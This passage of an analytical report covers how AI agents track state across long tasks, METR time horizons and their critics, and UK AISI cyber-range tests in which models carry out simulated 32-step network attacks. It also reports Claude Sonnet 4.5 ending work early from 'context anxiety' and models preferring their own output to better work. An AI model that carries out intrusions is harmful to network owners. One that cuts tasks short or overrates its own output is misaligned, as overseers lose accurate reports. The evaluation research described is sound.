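Rereading the environment helps with both. Suppose the migrating agent lists the tables on the new server, tries the password and looks for incoming orders after every fifth summary. Each check corrects the errors that have built up, so its picture of those facts stays at least 78% correct, however long the run lasts. Checking after every summary raises that minimum to 95%.

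Actual losses are less uniform than this. A good summariser recognises that the database password matters and keeps it every time, so the loss falls mostly on facts that seem trivial when the model writes the summary. Some facts also exist nowhere in the environment. The agent can find out from the server which tables have arrived, but it can't find out there why it abandoned an earlier method, or that the shop's owner asked it to leave the invoices alone. (Losing an instruction like that can do damage of its own.)

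### Notes, task lists and logs

An agent that writes a fact to a file can read the original wording later, so the fact doesn't have to survive a series of summaries. AI Engineer, a conference site, describes such a harness, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Given a request such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, one agent creates a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. Each feature has a flag showing whether it passes its tests. Later agents start with an empty context, read these files and build one feature at a time.

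The flags are useful because they describe the program's current state, and an agent can check any of them by rerunning its test. For the server migration, the equivalent would be a list of tables with a status for each, and a command that compares the row counts.

Agents also invent their own ways of taking notes. When Claude played Pokémon, it recorded how many steps it had spent training in one place and how many levels its Pikachu still had to gain. Without being told how to organise its memory, it drew maps of the regions it had explored and noted which attacks worked. After each context reset, it read the notes and carried on. Claude Code used to rely on users to save important facts to a file. It now saves memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

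Notes still require the agent to decide in advance what will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to predict which parts of a conversation later turns will need, so irreversibly discarding any of it can cause failures. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore store every event in a log outside the context window. Compaction removes events from the model's input but not from the log, so the model can go back and read, for example, the events that led up to an error.

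An agent with a complete log can recover any recorded fact, provided it realises that it needs to look. But if a colleague changed the database password and told nobody, the change isn't in the log.

### Sub-agents with fresh contexts

A main agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which starts with an empty context and sends back a short report. Anthropic's guide describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens to explore a question and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent's context fills much more slowly as a result.

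The sub-agent's report is another summary, however, and the sub-agent knows less about the whole job than the main agent does. *The Oracle and the Firm*, an essay on a commentator's personal site, contrasts this approach with a single compacted conversation, which stays more coherent because the same model handles everything and remembers small details that bear on the whole task. Claude Code tends to split up the work instead and, according to the essay, does this much more with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as significantly more dependable than earlier models at starting parallel sub-agents and keeping them going.

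Sub-agents working in parallel can also make each other's information out of date. If one renames a database table while another is writing a program that uses it, the second may keep using the old name.

### Retrieval and outdated facts

Retrieval systems choose what to show the model by how relevant it is to the current question. Relevance is a poor guide to the present state. If a password has changed, the old and new passwords are equally relevant to a question about it.

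*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that ordinary retrieval returned outdated values together with current ones and couldn't distinguish them. A fixed rule that removed facts once newer ones replaced them nearly eliminated the resulting errors. Searches using this rule took about 2 seconds, compared with 16 to 24 seconds for methods that used a language model to rank or verify the results.

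Outdated facts in memory can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) derives a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that the memory presents an outdated value, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit from whatever in the memory is still correct. Memory does more harm than good when ξη > b. If the memory presents an old value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the rest of the memory has to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help overall.

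The researchers tested this with streams of 160 tasks in which the right choice changed partway through without any announcement. One memory kept everything. Their own system, TEPA, counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts each stored item, and withdraws an item from use after enough contradictions. It keeps withdrawn items in an archive. These are the success rates after the facts had fully reversed:

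| Test | Keeps everything | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choice of tools | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Choice of tools with real files | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| A user's preferences | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.872 |

Fixed programs, not language models, made the choices in these three tests, so that differences in the results would come only from the memory. The tests therefore measure how much an outdated memory can harm an agent that trusts it, but they don't measure how far real models trust theirs. In the preference test, TEPA also did no better over the whole run than having no memory, so withdrawing old facts prevented harm but added little benefit.

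In a separate test, the researchers did use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and asked it about facts that newer statements had replaced. It answered 58% of the questions correctly with a memory that kept everything and 89% with TEPA. A much simpler rule, keeping only the latest value, also scored 89%. When questions required the model to link several facts, its score with TEPA fell to 4%.

Replacing old values works best when somebody states the new value outright. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on facts that the agent has to derive from several records. In the migration, "the old server is safe to erase" is such a fact. It is true only if the copy has finished, the tests have passed since the last change to the programs, and orders have stopped reaching the old machine.

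All four memory systems in the study did worse on these questions than BM25, a decades-old search method that ranks texts by matching words. The model that answered the questions could do the reasoning, since it got 96% right when the researchers gave it the relevant events. The memory systems also rarely accounted for what a change implied about earlier records. For example, if somebody edits the shop's programs on Thursday, Wednesday's successful test becomes weak evidence that they work, but no new record marks the test as out of date.

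Existing memory products have more basic problems as well. *StaleBench* (2026) compares how several of them handle facts that have changed:

- Mem0 lost its step for deciding between conflicting facts in an update, although its documented interface stayed the same.
- Graphiti decides which facts are outdated, then ignores those decisions when it retrieves them.
- LangMem, depending on the model it uses, either keeps every version or rewrites them into a chronology.
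- ERASE, when it ran on a small model, also changed facts that the new information had never mentioned.

A system that edits its memory correctly can still miss outdated entries if its search doesn't find them. In one of the benchmark's tests, a model decided which stored facts to rewrite or delete, and a reader using the result answered 98% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 81% when new facts used shortened names, because the search did not find the older entries under the full names.

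Agents can avoid many of these problems by not using memory for facts they can look up. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has a note that a meeting is in Room A, while the calendar shows Room B. As long as the agent can read the calendar, the note can't help and may do harm. But if somebody asks the agent to book their usual airline, the stored preference may be the only source.

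*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent can tell whether a stored fact is still true only by checking the live environment when it uses the fact. Checking takes extra work, so the agent has to choose between trusting its memory, verifying it and solving the problem again from scratch. The choice matters more for actions than for answers, because acting on an outdated fact may cause direct harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

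The migrating agent could make this choice with a simple calculation. If there is a 2% chance that the note "database copied" is wrong, and erasing the old server too early would lose ten hours of work, the expected loss from trusting the note is 12 minutes. Comparing the row counts takes one minute, so the agent should compare them. If the mistake would permanently destroy customer data, even a slow check is worthwhile.

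### A checked record of current beliefs

The methods so far mostly store what happened and leave the model to work out what is true now. A harness can instead require the agent to write down what it believes about the current state of the world and revise it after every action, much like the belief update engineers use for partially observable problems.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, built such a harness, called PoS ("Progression of States"). Its record lists the things that matter for the task, each one's condition and how they are connected, with a source and confidence level for each entry. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

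After each action, the model drafts a new version of the record. A checker, which runs on the same model, looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has observed. The agent then corrects the draft. The harness also measures whether the record shows progress over the last several steps. If it doesn't, the harness determines whether the agent is standing still, looping or changing things that don't matter, and restricts the agent's next action accordingly.

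The researchers compared PoS with five other ways of managing an agent's history, using three models and four benchmarks. The following results are success rates in percent for three of the benchmarks: ALFWorld, which has household chores; LOCA-Bench, which has tasks with long descriptions of the environment; and RCA-100, where the agent must diagnose faults in large software systems.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | PoS | PoS without the consistency check |
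|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| ALFWorld, Kimi K3 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi K3 | 69.7 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 |
| RCA-100, Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.3 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| RCA-100, Kimi K3 | 36.9 | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| RCA-100, GLM-5.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 47.6 |

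PoS was the best method in every case, including on the fourth benchmark, which tests medical diagnosis. On LOCA-Bench, however, the record provided almost no benefit without the consistency check. Two models scored about the same as with their full history, and Kimi K3 scored slightly lower. Writing down beliefs gives the agent a clearer picture, but it also keeps the agent's mistakes in its input permanently.

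Compressing the history often lowered performance. PACE, which keeps older events in more or less detail according to their predicted relevance, scored 25 to 28 percentage points below the full history on LOCA-Bench. On medical diagnosis with GLM-5.3, only PoS beat the full history. The researchers suggest that modern models handle long inputs well enough that losing information can hurt performance more than shortening the input helps. But when they increased the descriptions in LOCA-Bench from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, performance declined more slowly with ACON, a method that compresses the history once it passes a threshold, than with the full history.

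On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about 1.8 million tokens per case, five times as many as the agent with the full history. Nearly all of the increase came from writing and checking the record, while the main agent used 21% fewer tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from the additional computation.

The checker compares the record only with evidence the agent has already collected, so it can catch a belief that contradicts Tuesday's observations but not a password change on Wednesday that the agent didn't see. The list of things still to find out may prompt the agent to look again, but only if it suspects a change.

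A second system from 2026, BeliefWeaver, uses explicit beliefs to recover from failures. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that the cause of a failure often lies many steps back. BeliefWeaver keeps a list of possible explanations and a probability that each is still worth pursuing.

Suppose the shop's payment page fails after the migration. A language model proposes explanations, such as a missing database table or a wrong address for the payment service, and predicts what the agent should observe if each is right. The harness tests these predictions in a temporary copy of the environment. The agent then pursues the most promising explanation that fits the evidence, and a program scores the result. If the attempt fails, the harness returns the environment to its earlier state but keeps a record of what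 the agent learned. These findings can also change the probability of related explanations. Without the record, the agent might make the same mistake again.

The researchers tested BeliefWeaver with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 113 command-line tasks from three benchmarks. It scored 5.1 percentage points higher overall than the same model in an ordinary harness. Part of this gain may come from saving and restoring the environment, which BeliefWeaver also adds. The system depends on a program that scores every attempt, and an agent doing real work, such as the migration, often lacks anything comparable.

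### Gains from the harness and gains from training

The researchers compared each model with itself, so the improvements from PoS come entirely from the harness. The same is true of BeliefWeaver's 5.1 points. Wu and colleagues then trained a small, 9-billion-parameter model to take over some of the harness's recurring work, such as designing the diagnostic tests and judging their results. This version scored 9.8 points above the reported score of the ordinary harness and cut the estimated cost of calls to the large model by 54.8%. The training improved the harness, while the model carrying out the task stayed the same.

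The benefit of training a model to work with compaction is harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was trained this way, scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 52.8% for its predecessor. But the newer model also had other training and used a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI says compaction helped on long coding and cybersecurity challenges, but does not separate its effect from that of the other changes.

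Anthropic's experience suggests that training can replace parts of a harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it detected that its context window was filling up, which the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the model continued in the same conversation. Anthropic had to clear the window completely and start a new agent with a handoff file. When it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour had disappeared, so the resets were no longer useful.

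An engineer at Anthropic saw something similar with a harness for building whole applications. In its original form, one agent planned the application, a second built it in short stages, and a third opened the running program after each stage and clicked through it like a user. The engineer asked for a program for making video games. A single agent produced one in which the characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much.

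With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the division into stages and have the third agent test the program once, at the end. The test was still valuable for work near the limit of what the model could do, but was no longer needed for easier work. These are one engineer's impressions from a few projects, but the engineer kept the separate check of the running program after dropping the resets and the stages, which only helped the model stay organised.

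The trend has continued. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

The PoS results suggest that better models make some harness improvements unnecessary, but not all. On household chores, PoS added 26 points for the weakest of the three models and less than 4 for the strongest. On software faults, it added about 15 points for two of the models and more than 17 for GLM-5.3. In a household task, the agent can usually see whether a mug is in the microwave, but it has to infer the cause of a software fault from scattered evidence.

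### Is the problem already being solved?

There is a good case that state tracking is an ordinary engineering problem that developers are well on the way to solving. Databases, version control and automated tests have kept exact records for decades, and an agent that uses them doesn't need to keep the state in its context. Agents now work for a day or longer across many context windows. Developers also keep finding that new models no longer need the aids that earlier models did. This argument is close to Nijkamp and colleagues' view that continuous operation comes from the harness.

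The main reply is that memory and summaries preserve past events better than they preserve the current state. Gao and colleagues' results support this most directly, because their model could work out the current state from the right events, but the memory systems didn't supply those events. The outdated facts in StaleBench are another example. A longer or more faithful history would not fix either problem.

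The reply is weaker when an agent can easily check the world again. A coding agent can rerun its tests whenever it likes, which may be one reason long-running agents have succeeded first in software. The reply is stronger where nobody announces changes and checks are slow or risky. An intruder can keep a list of stolen passwords up to date by testing each one every morning, but the failed logins may alert the defenders.

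Research has concentrated on the easier half of the problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works, most of them from 2023 to 2026, by what they do with an agent's stored state. A work could count in several categories:

| Operation on stored state | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving it | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
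| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Undoing its effects | 27 |

The researchers don't present this as a complete count of the field. But many of their searches targeted work on control and recovery, so their choice of searches probably doesn't explain the imbalance. The imbalance is also shrinking, as the share of works that cover auditing, forgetting or undoing rose from 12% to 46% over the period.

None of the 435 works reports how often an agent recovers after its stored state becomes corrupted, or what resources recovery takes. In a long run, the recovery rate matters about as much as the error rate.

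## How long are the tasks agents can finish, and what stops them there?

Researchers know little about how often agents recover from mistaken beliefs about the world, but they have measured how long a task agents can finish, including any recoveries along the way. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, which grew from about an hour in early 2025 to roughly twelve hours a year later. METR can no longer measure the newest models reliably with its tasks. In real research work, agents can do much less without help.

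### From human working time to a time horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes a person, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8). It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

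Each agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 0.8. For the models in Kwa and colleagues' paper, it was typically one fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

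The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and METR stresses that it does not measure how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They type faster, and they take fewer actions because they look up less and often write a whole program in one go. An agent could therefore have a ten-hour time horizon without ever working for ten hours.

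METR also doesn't count a set of short tasks as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical example of a long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes new problems. Tasks like this require state tracking, because the new problems make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

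METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work because they are designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people who set the human times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An engineer who had run the online shop for years would know things about it that the instructions leave out, and would probably finish the same job faster than METR estimates.

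### Twelve hours, or somewhere between five and 66

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's tasks soon became too short for the best models. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones for a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. A LessWrong post on the new version, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, pointed out that growth since 2024 looked much faster than the old estimate, at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

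These are some of the 50% horizons behind the trend:

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March this already seemed much too low. But she didn't take the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly all of METR's tasks and few of the remaining ones were long enough to show where it would start to fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above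 16 hours were unreliable.

The length of the tasks is uncertain too. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look short if most people gave up on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so we can be more confident of how fast the horizons are growing than of how long they are. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

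Doubling the time horizon may also require more improvement at some lengths than at others. METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

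Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch in early 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve in the table above. It might explain some of the growth in 2024.

METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

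### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents finished work delegated by the company's own researchers. Agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

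OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier read the session records, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering on longer tasks. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

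In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46% because the intern works under human direction. Agents can finish much longer tasks when somebody corrects them now and then, so dangerous autonomy should be judged by what they can finish alone.

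A researcher might step in because she has changed her mind or sees a quicker way, so an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were together working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, so glancing at one agent between others takes a researcher very little time. Agents could therefore probably have finished somewhat more tasks alone than they did.

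### Work that Epoch would accept from its own staff

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks.

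Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. METR's horizons refer to roughly that level, since METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to the task. Work could be good by METR's measure and still fall short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

Epoch's test is small and covers the work of a single research organisation, but it is valuable because a person had to decide whether the output was good enough to use. This matters because, in METR's follow-up work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic checks.

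### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam compares them with OpenAI's internal data and with similar data in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. (A model card is a document a company publishes about a model's abilities and limits.)

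METR has no reliable time horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimates them from the models' scores on Epoch's index. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Agents inside OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively, so the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models on both sides. They are 111 and 114 for the original scenario of AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

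Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks needing results that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over messy real work. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

METR agrees with much of this. It warns on its page that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day. Naam's evidence is more useful for estimating the size of the gap, but it has several weaknesses for that purpose.

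One objection to Naam is that he compares company data with an extrapolation. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, even for models it has tested directly, and critics have questioned whether Epoch's index is the right basis for the conversion. Epoch's own test gives them some support, because two models with nearly the same index differed by 17 points on real work. The stronger of the two came from Anthropic, and another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. He points out that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data. Still, an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. Correcting for the factor of 2.3 from the human times would still leave a gap of about 14.

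The tasks are also not a random sample, because researchers choose what to delegate. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the success rate will overstate the agents' ability. If they try harder tasks as agents improve, the rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often than before, which is some evidence for the second possibility. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its trend doesn't have this problem.

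Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for example because the data the agent needs no longer exist or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. METR can at least remove tasks that turn out to be broken. Even a few impossible tasks have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours on METR's curve, with β at 0.86, and suppose that some of the tasks people give it can't be done by anyone:

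| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is five times shorter, while the 50% horizon is only a third shorter. If 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. A kind of work that agents nearly always fail at would have the same effect, and the difference between OpenAI's training-run checks and its inference coding suggests that such work exists.

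OpenAI's 80% horizon of 12 minutes may reflect a mixture of easy and hopeless tasks more than a steady decline in success as tasks get longer. The agent finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is perhaps two hours. If the 12-minute figure uses the same definition of success, the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's early data.

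The 50% level also gives a different picture of the pace. On METR's curve, we can work out how much a horizon has grown from the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new h / old h = (new odds / old odds)^(1/β)

Going from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds by 2.85, which corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long when β is 0.86. If the later figure is for October, the increase took about seven months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would almost quadruple in that period. This is only a rough check, because the result depends on the shape of the curve and on whether the tasks stayed comparable. But it suggests that unaided work at OpenAI has improved at something like METR's pace, from a much lower starting point.

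Naam is right that METR's time horizons don't show the length of real jobs that agents can take over. But the evidence doesn't establish that treating them that way is off by a factor of 33 or more, and there is even less evidence that real ability is growing slowly. An agent attempting something harmful may not need an 80% success rate if it can try repeatedly.

### Judgement where feedback is slow

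In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. But the model occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

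METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a test of conceptual reasoning and an open-ended research task with a written report. METR's 2026 evaluation of the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It based its view mainly on one machine-learning speed contest and on information from Anthropic, so the evaluation contains little direct evidence about judgement.

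The November update also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its researchers considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both cases, the agent can't run a test to find out whether its answer is good. Someone designing an evaluation has to predict whether it will measure anything worth knowing, and may learn only months later that it did not.

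Newsroom America connects this with how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code. It is much harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new kinds of task and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

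Epoch's staff similarly found that, in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other weaknesses harder to fix, because an agent that can't recognise the better of two reports gains little from writing a second one.

None of these is mainly a failure of state tracking. An agent may have an exact record of its first attempt, the data it used and the time remaining, and still not see that the attempt was mediocre, so adding a correct status report to its input on every turn would not fix the problem.

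However, the case for judgement as the bottleneck has gaps. METR chose its new tasks because they need judgement, so poor results on them can't show how often poor judgement stops agents on other tasks. OpenAI's agents failed at three quarters of complex inference coding, and a computer can at least partly check code. Those failures may come from a lack of skill, losing track of a large program or poor judgement about its design.

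Missing context is another possible cause. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. An agent without this knowledge starts with an incomplete picture, however well it updates that picture later. New employees have the same problem at first, but they fill the gaps by asking colleagues over a few weeks. In OptionWorld, too, agents most often failed because they did not obtain all the key facts in time.

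OpenAI's figures are consistent with agents having little judgement. Between January and August 2026, its researchers used agents more for every kind of research activity, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, though this may only be because researchers like making these decisions themselves.

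### What a longer horizon says about state tracking

An agent that finishes a task requiring state tracking must have tracked the state well enough or corrected its mistakes in time. If Claude Opus 4.6 finishes half of METR's twelve-hour tasks, its state tracking was good enough in at least half of those runs. The claim that agents inevitably lose track after an hour or two is therefore wrong for work of this kind.

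The time horizon gives no maximum, though, so it doesn't measure state tracking. In the toy model, where overall success is the product of the components, an agent succeeds half the time if its tracking holds up with probability 0.8 and everything else with probability 0.625. An agent with those two probabilities swapped also succeeds half the time, so both have the same time horizon. But better tracking is the most valuable improvement only for the second agent.

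An agent's time horizon can also grow without any improvement in its state tracking. Suppose a task takes a person twelve hours and an older agent 300 steps. A newer, more skilled agent writes most of the program at once and needs only 60 steps. Because it has far fewer chances to lose track, the compounding formula predicts a higher success rate even if it is no more accurate per step. Human time is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent must remember, and METR's finding that agents take fewer actions than people gives this concern some empirical support.

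METR's repeated tests suggest that agents' failures depend heavily on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed all six at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results. Assuming GPT-5 succeeded in half its attempts at the mixed tasks, about two thirds of all its failures were on tasks it never solved.

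Random slips in tracking would tend to produce mixed results, so they can't explain most of these failures. Something about the tasks themselves must have made the model fail every time. The cause could have been a missing skill or a decision the model always gets wrong. It could also have been a hidden change that the model never checks for, which would still be a tracking failure.

The flat stretch in Fithian's analysis also fits poorly with the idea that agents fail mainly by accumulating errors. The 30-minute tasks were barely harder than the 2-minute tasks, even though they give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Above 30 minutes, difficulty did rise with length, and accumulated errors may matter more there. However, METR's tasks come from several collections, and differences between them may explain some of this pattern.

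METR's tasks also require less state tracking than much real work does, since in a typical coding task no colleague changes a password partway through. Success on twelve-hour tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice such a change.

OpenAI's records of human interventions could help separate the causes, because every intervention supplies something the agent lacked. A researcher might remind the agent of a result it had already obtained, tell it about a change it could not have seen, or ask it to abandon a poor approach. The first two update the agent's information about its situation, while the third replaces its judgement. In September, OpenAI published how often people intervened but not what they wrote.

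## Does losing track stop agents from completing cyberattacks or copying themselves?

The time horizons discussed so far are for useful work. To measure harmful operations without harming anyone, researchers build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to carry out a whole attack. In range tests published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, every model got stuck partway through until April 2026. In December, AISI reported that two models had completed its hardest range in every run they finished.

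### Thirty-two steps

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts.

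AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier version had failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure gave little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

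The averages are weak evidence that agents got stuck at particular hard steps rather than slipping at random. If every step were equally likely to end a run, an average of 16 steps would mean that about 22% of runs reached the end. None of Opus 4.6's ten runs did, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The seven unsuccessful runs of the first Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, whereas the same assumption, fitted to its three successes, predicts about 12. Some runs may instead have stopped because they used up their tokens.

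In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI notes that it's impossible to tell from such a result whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

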